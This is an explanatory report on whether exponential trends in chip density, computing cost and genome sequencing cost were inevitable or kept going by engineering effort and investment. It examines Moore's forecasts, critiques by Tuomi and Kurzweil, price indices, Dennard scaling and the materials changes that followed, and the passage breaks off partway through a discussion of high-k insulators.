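# Were exponential trends in computing and DNA sequencing inevitable, or sustained by engineering effort?

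## What are the trends, and what would make them inevitable?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, which engineers have usually put at two years since 1975. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the early chip company Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, described the pattern in 1965, and chipmakers roughly kept to it for the next fifty years. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen even faster since 2001 than the halving every two years that would match Moore's law.

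People who study technology disagree about why exponential trends last. Some think that chips and sequencing machines were bound to improve roughly as they did. Others think the trends lasted only because engineers solved one problem after another and somebody kept paying them.

### Chips and genomes

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A small voltage on one of its terminals controls whether current flows between the other two, so one transistor can turn others on or off. A few dozen transistors wired together in the right pattern can add two binary digits or store one.

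A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries many such switches and the wiring between them. Manufacturers print the pattern for all the transistors onto the silicon with light, layer by layer, so a chip with twice as many transistors in the same area can cost little more to make, and each transistor gets cheaper. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, estimated that chips with about 50 components then gave the lowest cost per component. Fifty years later, a graphics chip from Nvidia held over nine billion transistors, as Laws (2015) noted in *Moore's Law@50*. That is an increase of about 27 doublings, although the earlier figure is for the cheapest design per component and the later one is for an especially large chip.

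DNA is a long molecule that carries hereditary information in a string of four chemical units, called bases and written A, C, G and T. Sequencing DNA means working out the order of its bases. One representative copy of the human genome has about 3 billion bases, according to a primer from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). Laboratories can't read it from end to end with the usual methods, so they break the DNA into pieces, use chemical reactions to find the order of the bases in each piece, and fit the pieces back together with a computer.

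The standard cost figures come from the same institute, NHGRI, which tracked spending at the sequencing centres it funds. They include wages, chemicals, machines and overheads, but leave out most of the analysis that follows sequencing. In DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, a copy of that series, the cost of sequencing a human genome falls from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $500 in May 2022. The cost fell 190,000-fold, halving every 14 months on average, though it fell in bursts. A quantity that doubled every two years would have grown about 1,300-fold over the same period. As of November 2026, the version in Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* still ended in 2022.

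### Exponential change

Both trends are roughly exponential, meaning that the quantity changes by a constant percentage in each period rather than a constant amount. If a chip holds 1,000 components and that number doubles every two years, chips will hold 2,000 after two years, 32,000 after ten, and about a million after twenty. The first two years add a thousand components and the last two add about half a million, but the number doubles in both periods. The time it takes to double is called the doubling time, and the equivalent measure for a falling cost is the halving time.

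On an ordinary graph, exponential growth looks almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Engineers therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, as in 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Exponential growth forms a straight line on this scale. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means the pace has changed. NHGRI plots its sequencing costs this way, beside a straight line for Moore's law. The costs drop sharply away from that line in January 2008, when the centres switched to a new kind of machine.

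The percentages cause some confusion. Doubling every two years does not mean growing 50% a year, because the second year's growth builds on the first. It means growing about 41% a year, since 1.41 × 1.41 is roughly 2. Economists often give the figure as 35%, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) do in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, and they mean the same trend. Theirs is the continuous rate, the one that applies if growth compounds at every instant and not once a year. To get it, divide the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) by the doubling time:

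continuous growth rate = 0.693 / 2 years ≈ 0.35 per year

A cost that halves every two years falls by about 29% a year.

A straight line on a logarithmic plot does not reveal what keeps it straight. Bloom and colleagues split the growth rate into two terms:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research effort here is roughly the number of researchers that the spending could hire, and research productivity is the growth each researcher produces. The line is straight if both stay constant, but also if productivity halves while effort doubles. The graph alone therefore cannot show whether a technology kept its pace with constant effort or needed twice as many researchers to do so.

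### Three explanations

According to the fixed-path explanation, a trend follows much the same course whoever does the work. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technologies develop by an inner logic that people can do little to alter. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of the magazine *Wired*, argues for it in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay on his website The Technium. He argues that circuits become faster, cheaper and more reliable as they shrink, so any society that starts shrinking them has strong reasons to continue. He also points out that some of these trends began before anyone knew about them. Rob Carlson, a biophysicist who plotted early sequencing costs, told Kelly that reviewers of his first papers knew of no evidence for an exponential fall. A trend can't begin as a self-fulfilling prophecy if nobody knows about it. I think this is Kelly's best point,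 but it counts only against the idea that belief alone drives a trend. Researchers who had never seen the curve could still have been working hard, with growing budgets, to make sequencing cheaper.

The production explanation is that costs fall as a by-product of making more units. Workers make fewer mistakes, managers find waste and suppliers build better tools. Economists call the resulting pattern an experience curve, or Wright's law, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Because costs depend on this total rather than on time, a factory that makes the same number of units every year sees its costs fall more and more slowly, as each doubling takes longer than the last. Costs fall exponentially over time only if production grows exponentially, and the graph then looks the same as the one a fixed path would produce.

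The effort explanation holds that a trend lasts only while people deliberately put more work into it and keep that work coordinated. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the engineer Chris Mack denies that anything about the law was inevitable and credits engineers and companies who feared falling behind their rivals. The historian Cyrus Mody explains the need for coordination in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* Chipmaking has many interdependent steps, and different firms supply the tools and materials for each. A change to one step forces changes in the steps before and after it, so firms have to plan long before the chip that needs the change exists, without seeing everything the others are doing. A public target such as "double by this date" gives them a common goal. Mody reports that another historian, David Brock, considers Moore's law more like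 an act of Congress than a law of nature, because the industry's leading institutions found it useful and agreed to maintain it.

These explanations lead to different expectations when circumstances change.

| Change | Fixed path | By-product of production | Growing, coordinated effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding stops growing | The trend keeps its pace | The trend keeps its pace as long as production keeps growing | The trend slows, even though nobody has cut anything |
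| Demand collapses | The trend continues, perhaps later or more slowly | The trend slows, because firms make fewer units | The trend slows or stops, because firms lose the money and the reason to invest |
| Demand jumps | Little changes | Costs fall faster, even without new research | Costs fall faster once firms spend the extra revenue on research |
| Competition weakens | Little changes | Little changes unless firms cut production | Firms slow down to whatever pace suits their profits |
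| Firms lose their shared target | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | Suppliers fall out of step and the trend slows |

Flat funding gives the clearest test because the two sides directly contradict each other about it. Kelly imagines a world in which the Soviet Union won the Cold War and predicts that its scientists would still have seen "chips improving exponentially as constant linear effort is applied". This is what Bloom and colleagues call constant research productivity, where a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth indefinitely. They tested this hypothesis and rejected it for chips.

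Most of the other predictions are harder to check because production, research budgets and demand rose together through most of the history of chips, and any of the explanations fits a period like that. The informative episodes are those in which these factors didn't move together, such as when a new method arrives before production volume grows, or when a dominant firm faces no rival for a while. More than one explanation can also be partly true. Physics may determine which improvements are possible, while production experience yields some of them and paid research yields the rest. The question then is how much of the trend would survive without each factor.

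### Inevitable in what sense?

"Inevitable" can mean that something would have happened whatever else had happened, which this report calls strict inevitability. More often people mean that someone would have done it, given the demand and the investment.

The usual evidence for inevitability is simultaneous invention. Kelly argues elsewhere on The Technium that if discoveries were inevitable, the people who make them should be interchangeable, and that the many cases of independent invention bear this out. The economic historian Joel Mokyr accepts much of this, but argues in *King Kong and Cold Fusion* (2001) that such cases show only that individuals are replaceable, while the knowledge they shared may not be. The light bulb is easy to imagine without Edison, but much harder to imagine without the discovery of electricity. Mokyr identifies three points where history could have gone differently: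 people might never have acquired the relevant knowledge of nature, never turned it into a working technique, or never adopted the technique.

So a claim that a trend was inevitable under certain conditions is more interesting when it requires fewer conditions. "Given solid-state physics and some customers, chips would have kept improving" is a strong claim that could be false. "Given that firms would spend whatever each doubling required, the doublings were inevitable" is nearly a tautology, and someone who attributes the trend to engineering effort could accept it without changing their view.

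Whether a trend's direction was inevitable is also a separate question from whether its rate was. Someone can believe that chips were always going to get denser without believing that their density had to double every two years. Kelly thinks the progression is inevitable but the slope depends on the economy. His examples show how much the slope can change. For decades IBM dominated hard disks and raised their storage density by about 25% a year, which kept its profits comfortable. Competitors whose disks were improving faster then forced IBM to speed up. In 1990 it raised its target to 60% a year, and by the late 1990s the rate had passed 100%. The doubling time had fallen from about three years to less than one.

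The rate changed even more in telecommunications. Larry Roberts, the principal architect of the early computer network ARPANET, told Kelly that the cost of carrying data halved every 79 months until the United States deregulated the industry in about 1993, and every 12 months afterwards, once optical fibre was in place. Over ten years, the slower rate cuts a cost to about a third of its starting value, and the faster rate cuts it to about a thousandth. Both are exponential declines, so either would fit the claim that the direction of the trend is inevitable. But if that claim leaves the rate open, it is little help in predicting what a computer or a genome will cost in ten years.

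Despite his talk of fate, Kelly claims only that the direction of the trend is inevitable, and only for societies that have already invented microelectronics. Brock and Mody do not deny that materials matter. Mody says that if the world economy broke down, or the market for microprocessors vanished, firms would lack the capital and the incentive to go on. That does not quite contradict the Soviet thought experiment, since a Soviet state would presumably still have wanted better electronics for its missiles and paid for them. The dispute is over how much demand and spending it takes to keep a trend going, and whether that amount stays the same from one doubling to the next.

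## Has computing improved at a steady rate?

The record of chip improvement is less regular than the familiar straight-line graph suggests. Chipmakers fell behind Moore's predicted rate for part of the 1960s, Moore revised his prediction after ten years, and engineers have repeatedly changed what they count. If chips followed a fixed path, they should have improved at about the same rate regardless of what companies were making or who was buying.

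### From one year to two

Moore's 1965 argument began with cost. Adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper only up to a point, because a more complex chip is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. Beyond that point, the wasted chips cost more than the extra components save. At any given time, then, a certain number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore estimated that this number was about ten in 1962 and 50 in 1965, and expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965.

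To look further ahead, Moore plotted the number of components on five Fairchild products. The earliest was a single transistor from 1959, which isn't an integrated circuit, and the latest was a chip with about 64 components that Fairchild had not yet released. The number of components doubled about every year along the line through these points, and Moore extended the line ten years, to about 65,000 components in 1975. That was a bold forecast from six years of one company's data, and he had a motive for optimism. Laws notes that the article began as an internal document meant to persuade Fairchild's customers to use the newest technology.

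Moore expected the doublings to require engineering work. The main obstacle was yield, the share of chips that work. He thought manufacturers could raise it as far as was worth paying for, without any new basic research: "Only the engineering effort is needed." He assumed firms would make that effort if it was profitable.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, compared the forecast with what had happened. The most complex chip on his graph was a new Intel memory that stored 16,384 bits. Mack, in IEEE Spectrum, estimates that it had about 32,000 components, half of what Moore had predicted, which put it one year behind his forecast of yearly doubling.

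Moore then worked out where the growth since 1959 had come from. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines let about 32 times as many components fit in the same area. Together, these account for a 640-fold increase, but doubling every year since 1959 required an increase of about 65,000-fold. Moore credited the missing factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps that insulate components.

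Later accounts divide the credit differently. Mack gives about half to cleverness. The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, a sceptical review from 2002, gives it two-thirds. Moore himself used to say half, but Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, admitted that about 60% really came from larger chips and finer lines. The 1975 figures settle the matter. Because the three factors multiply, the fair way to compare them is to count doublings:

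| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | 31% |
| Cleverness | 100 | 6.6 | 42% |

If the last chip had 32,000 components rather than 65,000, the share attributed to cleverness drops to about 38%, which is still the largest of the three.

The gains from cleverness were also about to run out. The new memory was a charge-coupled device, or CCD, which stores each bit as a small packet of electric charge and passes the packets along a row. Its components sit side by side with no contacts between them, so designers have almost no empty space left to remove. Moore thought cleverness might give another factor of four at most. Without it, he expected the number of components to double about every two years by the end of the decade.

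He allowed five years for the slowdown because he knew Intel had almost finished a CCD memory with four times the capacity and was developing a still larger one. These would have sustained the old growth rate for a while. Neither reached the market, because engineers discovered that traces of radioactive material in the packaging gave off particles that could erase a stored bit, and CCDs were especially sensitive to them. The growth rate therefore dropped at once rather than after five years.

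Moore's forecast of the new rate was about right, but he got its timing wrong. His own figures, a 640-fold increase in 16 years, imply a doubling every 21 months. In 1995, he found that this rate matched the twenty years after his forecast more closely than the two-year doubling he had predicted.

The slowdown of 1975 came because one source of improvement, the empty space on chips, had been used up, not because anyone had cut a budget. Someone who believes in a fixed path can accept this, since that space would run out in any society. But the path then has no constant rate, and nobody could have predicted the slowdown from the line on the graph. Moore foresaw it because he knew how the chips were laid out.

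### The missing years

Moore's 1975 graph has a few chips from the early 1960s and a cluster from the early 1970s, but none from 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that hardly any product from those years had come close to the complexity that manufacturers could achieve. He was plotting the limit of what was commercially possible, so he left out chips that fell well short of it.

The industry had struggled to design products, for reasons Tuomi takes from the same 1979 paper. Larger circuits each tended to suit only one customer, and Moore remembered meetings about how to produce several hundred new types of chip a week in batches of 10 to 100. Packages also had too few pins to connect a complicated chip to everything around it. By Moore's account, the industry never really solved these problems but found products that avoided them. Four chips were enough for a pocket calculator, which sold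 in large numbers, and memory chips were easy to design and useful in any computer.

For several years, factories could have made more complex chips than anyone had a use for. Manufacturing kept improving during that time, but the chips on sale fell behind what factories could make, and they caught up after somebody found a product worth making in bulk. This is some evidence against the idea that progress in shrinking circuits sustains itself.

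Most readers never learned about the gap. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, wrote articles on microelectronics for *Science* and *Scientific American*, and both used the same curve. Moore's label had referred to "complex integrated circuits", but Noyce's version in *Science* was labelled only as circuit complexity over time and didn't mention how Moore had chosen the points. It looked as though the complexity of chips in general had doubled every year for almost two decades. Other writers copied the graphs widely, and this tidier version became better known than Moore's.

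Moore's selection rule makes sense for his purpose, but it weakens the graph as a test of steady progress. If chips far below the line don't count, a period in which every chip was far below it would leave a gap in the graph instead of showing a slowdown. Chips could fall far below the line. Tuomi points out that most of the Intel chips from 1977 and 1978 plotted in Moore's 1979 paper have a tenth, a hundredth or even a thousandth of the components at the limit.

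### What to count

The measure used for Moore's law changed as well. In 1965 Moore counted components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but by 1975 he was counting them on the most complex chip for sale. In the early 1980s engineers mostly applied the law to dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, the main working memory of a computer. A DRAM chip repeats one simple cell thousands or millions of times, so its makers could pack it as tightly as their equipment allowed. Microprocessors, which carry out a program's instructions, have many different parts and held fewer transistors in the same area. They were left off graphs of the law for a while and returned later, often with a new measure such as instructions per second.

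Memory chips improved fairly regularly once they had become the standard. In a sample of 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months. An exponential curve with that doubling time explains 76% of the variation between the chips, which is a good fit for five generations of a product from competing firms.

The 26-month doubling time is for transistors in a given area, while the figure Mack gives in IEEE Spectrum for memory chips, 18 months or so, is for transistors on a whole chip. Chips were also getting larger, so the count per chip should grow faster. Many disagreements about Moore's law arise because the two sides are reporting real trends in different quantities.

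The choice of date causes a similar problem. Tuomi gives the example of the 16-kilobit DRAM chip, which went on sale in 1976. If it is dated instead by the year when it was cheapest to make, judging by the numbers shipped, it belongs in about 1983. That seven-year difference equals three and a half doublings at the two-year rate. Most versions of the graph don't include an explanation of which date they use, and it is easy to draw a straight line through points that can be moved along the time axis.

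Tuomi then tested the law against Intel's own list of its microprocessors. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, about every 33 months after the 386 family arrived in the 1980s, and about every 54 months within the Pentium families of the 1990s. He concluded that the law had never been valid.

Tuomi's figures also support a more favorable reading of Moore's law. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every two years would have produced about 52 million, so the forecast is off by about a fifth after 29 years. Tuomi is right to reject the popular version of the law, because doubling every 18 months gives a figure 1.4 billion transistors too high.

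The average growth rate can be higher than the rate in later periods because transistor counts sometimes jumped. In June 1998 Intel released a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million. The extra transistors were cache, a small, fast memory that Intel had decided to put on the same chip. Memory is denser than the rest of a processor, so moving it onto the chip raised the transistor count without a comparable improvement in manufacturing. Some of the regularity in the long-run figures comes from decisions like this one.

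### Prices

Buyers care less about transistors than about what they get for their money. This is hard to measure because this year's computer may cost the same as last year's but be much better. Economists have two main ways to account for these improvements. A matched-model index tracks the price of the same product from one year to the next. A hedonic index uses statistical estimates of what buyers pay for each feature, such as speed or memory, to calculate what the same set of features would have cost in another year.

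The choice of method greatly affects the measured rate of improvement. For computer processors between 1972 and 1984, one study that Tuomi cites found that prices fell 19% a year by the hedonic method and 8.5% by the matched-model method. The matched-model index can miss an improvement when a company sells a better machine at the old price and doesn't change the prices of its older machines, because no individual model becomes cheaper.

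Tuomi also collected rates by period. The chip figures come from Bruce Grimm, a US government economist, and the desktop computer figures come from Ernst Berndt and colleagues. The last column shows each rate as a halving time.

| Product | Period | Average fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 1974–1979 | 41% | 16 months |
| Memory chips | 1980–1985 | 37% | 18 months |
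| Memory chips | 1986–1996 | 19% | 39 months |
| Microprocessors | 1985–1996 | 35% | 19 months |
| Desktop computers | 1976–1989 | 18% | 42 months |
| Desktop computers | 1989–1994 | 34% | 20 months |
| Desktop computers | 1994–1999 | 41% | 16 months |

The table shows no single steady rate. Memory prices fell half as fast after 1985 as before, while desktop computer prices began to fall faster in the same years. Rates vary even more from year to year. Microprocessor prices fell 12% in 1988 and 66% in 1995, but engineering can't have improved five times as fast in 1995 as in 1988. Prices also move with shortages, gluts and competition, so they are a poor guide to technical progress over a year or two.

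The halving times differ from Tuomi's, which are too long. He gives 24 months for desktop computers in the late 1990s, but a price that falls 41% a year halves in about 16. The mistake affects his conclusion that computing never halved in price every 18 months. In this series, its price halved faster than that from 1994 to 1999. But this is only one series. The economist Ariel Pakes estimated that personal computer prices fell by just 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, and some methods show them rising in the late 1990s.

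Economists had a similar argument about the years after 2000, when the official US price index for microprocessors, a matched-model index, began to fall much more slowly. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that the slowdown was largely an illusion. Intel had stopped cutting the prices of its older chips when better ones came out, so the index no longer captured the improvement. Their own hedonic index kept falling quickly. Kenneth Flamm looked at a wider range of prices and costs and concluded that the slowdown was real.

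Physical measurements avoid the problem of Intel's price list. A plot in Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* shows the smallest area a transistor can occupy in each generation of manufacturing, calculated from the spacing of its wires and gates. Over the five generations from 1994 to 2002, density doubled steadily every 2.2 years. The later generations have to be treated separately, which suggests that something changed early in the century, whatever happened to prices. But buyers pay for more than density, so the plot can't show how much of the price slowdown was real.

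### A century of computing

All of this concerns chips, which are only the latest way to build a computer. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that the trend is much older than chips. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. He grouped them into five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever one approached its limits, another replaced it and the curve kept rising.

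This is probably the best evidence that the trend was inevitable. As with early sequencing costs, the trend began before anyone had plotted it, and engineers working with relays in the 1930s had little in common with chipmakers except that both wanted faster calculation. If their machines fit the same curve, neither the properties of silicon nor the practices of one industry can explain it.

Kurzweil argues that the growth rate of computing has itself grown, which he calls "double" exponential growth. In his account, computing power per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the end of the century. His line curves upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant rate would be straight.

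The data deserve some caution. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, the list of sources for a later version of the chart, includes an army history of early computers, but also magazine articles and several chronologies from enthusiasts' websites. These are reasonable places to look up an old machine's speed and price, but they don't amount to a systematic sample, and someone who chooses notable machines will tend to pick ones that were ahead of their time.

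The economist William Nordhaus assembled a more careful series. He expressed the performance of very different machines in standardised operations per second and adjusted their cost for inflation, as AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* explains. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) found that computing improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War. From 1940 to 2001, computing power grew by 55% a year on average.

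A tenfold gain in a century is about 2.3% a year, or a doubling every 30 years, while growth of 55% a year means a doubling every 19 months. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002) put the average since 1900 at 30 to 35% a year, which is correct as an average but describes neither the slow growth before the war nor the fast growth after it. Growth after the war was also uneven. AI Impacts reads Nordhaus's figures as a tenfold improvement every four years in the 1980s and 1990s, or a doubling about every 14 months.

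The published version, Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, again reports a major break around the war. It estimates the total gain over calculation by hand at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard of comparison. That range is equivalent to about 41 to 46 doublings, so the uncertainty hardly affects the average growth rate and can't account for a change from 2% a year to 55%.

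Kurzweil's curve looks smoother across the same years. It doubles every three years from 1910 to 1950, which gives a 10,000-fold improvement, far more than Nordhaus found for the century before the war. Both could be right if most of the gain came in the 1940s, when relays and then vacuum tubes replaced gears. A line fitted from 1910 to 1950 would make that jump look like forty years of steady improvement.

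The break weakens the case for a trend that began long before chips. It doesn't show whether electronics or government money started the faster growth, because electronics arrived just as governments at war began paying for machines to break codes and calculate the paths of shells.

### Tuomi against Kurzweil

Kurzweil replied to Tuomi's criticism by comparing two computers. He wrote that the one he had used at MIT in 1967 cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second, while the one he had just bought for $2,000 ran a billion. If Tuomi were right, he argued, neither could have existed. He also accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress was linear. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* treats the exchange as an example of the confusion that loose talk about exponentials can cause.

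The comparison does show that the improvement was enormous, on the order of several million-fold. Tuomi never denied that, and growth that isn't steadily exponential need not be linear. Comparing two machines also can't show whether growth between them was steady, because the average doubling time is the same whether growth was smooth, stopped for ten years or came in three leaps.

Tuomi claimed too much. Doubling every two years describes Intel's transistor counts over three decades fairly well, and his arithmetic understates how fast prices fell. His stronger point is that the rate kept changing, and his critics' data support it. The doubling time shrinks from three years to one in Kurzweil's data, and the growth rate rises more than twentyfold in Nordhaus's.

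Such changes are hard to see on long graphs. If performance doubles every two years, a three-year halt lowers the rest of the line by only about 4% of the height of a logarithmic graph covering a trillion-fold improvement. That would look like a small wobble, but it would seriously harm a company that had planned its products around the trend.

It is therefore still possible that computing followed a fixed path in a weak sense. For more than eighty years, people who wanted faster calculation kept finding ways to get it, and the gains compounded. But no law has fixed the rate of improvement. It has differed by a factor of two or more between products and between decades, and by far more between the years before and after the Second World War.

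Tuomi argues that the growth nevertheless lasted because a new market rescued the chip industry each time it reached its limits: first calculators, then larger computers, then the IBM PC in the 1980s and the web in the 1990s. Most of those inventions came from outside the industry. A determinist would answer that cheap chips were bound to attract new uses, and that if the IBM PC had failed, some other machine would have sold in its place. The gap from 1965 to 1968 shows that new uses could arrive late, but not whether they could have failed to arrive at all.

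## What did engineers do to keep chips improving?

New markets gave chipmakers a reason to continue, but engineers still had to make each generation of transistors smaller and cheaper than the last. For about thirty years, shrinking a transistor improved almost everything about it at once. Since the early 2000s, shrinking has brought fewer benefits, and engineers have had to change the transistor's materials and shape, and eventually the light used to print it.

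### Why larger circuits cost less per component

Adding components to a chip spreads its fixed costs over more components but also raises the risk of defects. Moore's lowest-cost number of components balances these two effects. In 1965 the main fixed cost was the package around the chip, which, as Moore noted, cost far more than the silicon inside.

In the early days of chipmaking, a chip with eight transistors side by side worked about as often as a single transistor did. Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum that this was because defects land on silicon like spatters of paint, and one spot can cover several neighbouring transistors. Moore later recalled that only 10 to 20% of individual transistors worked at the time. If each of the eight had an independent 20% chance of working, only about three chips in a million would have eight good ones, which is why defects seemed at first to rule out large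 circuits.

A simplified calculation shows why the cost per component has a minimum. Suppose a chip costs $10 to make whatever its size, and the area that 50 components occupy contains one defect on average. If defects fall at random, a chip with n components has none with probability e^(−n/50), so:

cost per working component = $10 / (n × e^(−n/50))

| Components per chip | Chips that work | Cost per working component |
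|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | $1.22 |
| 25 | 61% | $0.66 |
| 50 | 37% | $0.54 |
| 100 | 14% | $0.74 |
| 200 | 2% | $2.73 |

The cheapest design here has 50 components, even though the manufacturer throws away nearly two-thirds of the chips. If engineers then halve either the number of defects or the area of each component, the cheapest design has 100 components and the minimum cost drops to 27 cents. Moore (1975) still saw nothing fundamental about the defects, and manufacturers kept reducing them. By Mack's figures, about 20% of chips worked in the 1970s, compared with 80 to 90% in 2015.

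### The cost of a transistor

In a large modern chip, the silicon costs more than the package, so the cost of a transistor is roughly the cost of finished silicon per unit of area multiplied by the area the transistor occupies. For decades manufacturers kept the cost per unit of area about constant while they shrank the transistors. Moore put the price of finished silicon at about a billion dollars an acre, or about $25 per square centimetre.

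Engineers had to work steadily to keep manufacturing costs down, because the machines became far more expensive. By 2015, a machine for lithography, the step that uses light to print the circuit's pattern on silicon, cost 100 times as much as one had 35 years earlier. It also printed 100 times as fast, which cancelled the increase. Manufacturers saved more by moving to larger wafers, the round silicon discs that they cut into chips, since many steps treat a whole wafer at once.

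In the decade before 2015 they no longer kept up. Mack estimates that the cost of finished silicon rose by about 10% a year, mainly because fine patterns had become so hard to print. The area of a transistor shrank by about 25% a year. Together:

1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825

With silicon costs rising by 10% a year, a transistor still became 17.5% cheaper each year, compared with 25% if those costs had stayed flat. That lengthened the halving time from 2.4 years to 3.6. Silicon costs would have had to rise by a third each year to cancel the gain, because 1.333 × 0.75 = 1. Slower shrinking could also cancel it, since transistors have to shrink by about 9% a year to offset a 10% rise in silicon costs.

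### Dennard scaling

Smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues set out a rule for shrinking them in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). They divided every dimension of a transistor, including the thickness of its layers, by the same factor, κ. They also divided the voltages by κ and multiplied by κ the concentration of impurities that make silicon conduct. In practice κ has usually been about 1.4 per generation, according to the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).

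| Quantity | Multiplied by | If κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and thickness | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Time to switch | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Energy per switch | 1/κ³ | 0.36 |
| Power per transistor | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Transistors per unit of area | κ² | 1.96 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

The energy falls so fast because it depends on the capacitance (how much charge the circuit needs to change its voltage) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by κ and the squared voltage by κ², so the energy falls by κ³. The transistor also switches κ times as often, so its power falls only by κ². Since κ² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the chip gets no hotter. Dennard and his colleagues tested the scaling with κ = 5. After they rescaled the measurements, the small transistors behaved very much like the large ones.

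Other people were working on the same problem. The Computer History Museum's *1974*, a page on the history of scaling, lists a 1962 report by Thomas Stanley and a 1972 paper by Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead. This is what we would expect if any competent physicist could have found the rule.

Chipmakers did not at first lower voltage as the rule required. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues describe in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* how chipmakers kept the supply at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with existing systems. Power use rose from one watt per chip to more than ten. To reduce it, the industry moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws power almost only when it switches, which cut power use about tenfold. Voltages began to fall in step with transistor size only in the mid-1990s, and did so for about a decade.

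Even then chips got hotter, because designers raised the clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes per second, faster than the rule allowed. The frequency roughly doubled with each generation, while transistors became only about 1.4 times as fast. Designers made up the difference by having the processor do less work in each step. From the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, power per unit of area rose about 30-fold.

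### Why clock speeds stalled

Dennard and his colleagues had found one property that would not scale. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, because some electrons in warm silicon always have enough energy to cross the barrier that should stop them. The barrier's height sets the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they also have to lower the threshold to keep the transistor from becoming slow.

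Leakage grows about tenfold each time the threshold drops by 0.1 volts. Thresholds were once around 0.8 volts, so lowering them to 0.3 would increase leakage 100,000-fold. For years the current was too small to matter much, but by the 90-nanometre generation of 2003 (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), leakage accounted for a significant part of the power a fast chip used. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (2006), Dennard, Cai and Kumar concluded that reducing the voltage and threshold further would increase the total power needed for the same performance. Colder chips would leak less, but for most computers the refrigeration would cost more than it saved.

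Accounts of when Dennard scaling ended differ by several years. Horowitz and colleagues saw voltages stall from the 130-nanometre generation (about 2001). The blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) puts the end in 2007.

With voltage fixed, a chip that shrinks and speeds up at the old rates uses twice as much power per unit of area each generation. Processors were already near the limit of fan cooling, which Horowitz (2014) puts at about 100 watts for a cheap, reasonably quiet cooler. Chipmakers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip.

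Several slower cores can do more work for the same power than one fast one. After adjusting for manufacturing technology, the National Research Council found that Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as its 486 but used 23 times as much power. But a program benefits from several cores only if programmers can divide its work between them. The performance of a single processor had grown by more than 50% a year for 16 years. It then grew much more slowly, although the number of transistors kept rising.

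### New materials and shapes

Because of the new limits, engineers looked for other ways to improve transistors, such as straining the silicon. They put materials with a different atomic spacing beside the channel, the path the current takes through the transistor, to stretch or squeeze the crystal. Charge moves more easily through strained silicon, so the transistor switches faster without being smaller. Dennard, Cai and Kumar noted that by 2006 strain was providing some of the speed that shrinking used to provide.

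A harder problem was the insulator between the channel and the gate, the terminal that switches the current. It has to be thin so that the gate's electric field can reach the channel. When Intel's engineers had thinned it to 1.2 nanometres, about five atoms, electrons began to pass straight through it, an effect called quantum tunnelling. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) reports that this leakage grew about 100-fold in a few years.

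Engineers needed an insulator that was thick enough to stop electrons but still let the electric field through. This depends on the material's dielectric constant, k, which is about 4 for the silicon dioxide that chipmakers had always used. An insulator with a k of 20 can be five times as thick and have the same electrical effect. For two years, every material Intel tried worked badly because charge got stuck in the material's slightly uneven surface. Building the insulator one layer of atoms at a time solved that problem, but the transistors still needed too much voltage to turn on and conducted slowly.

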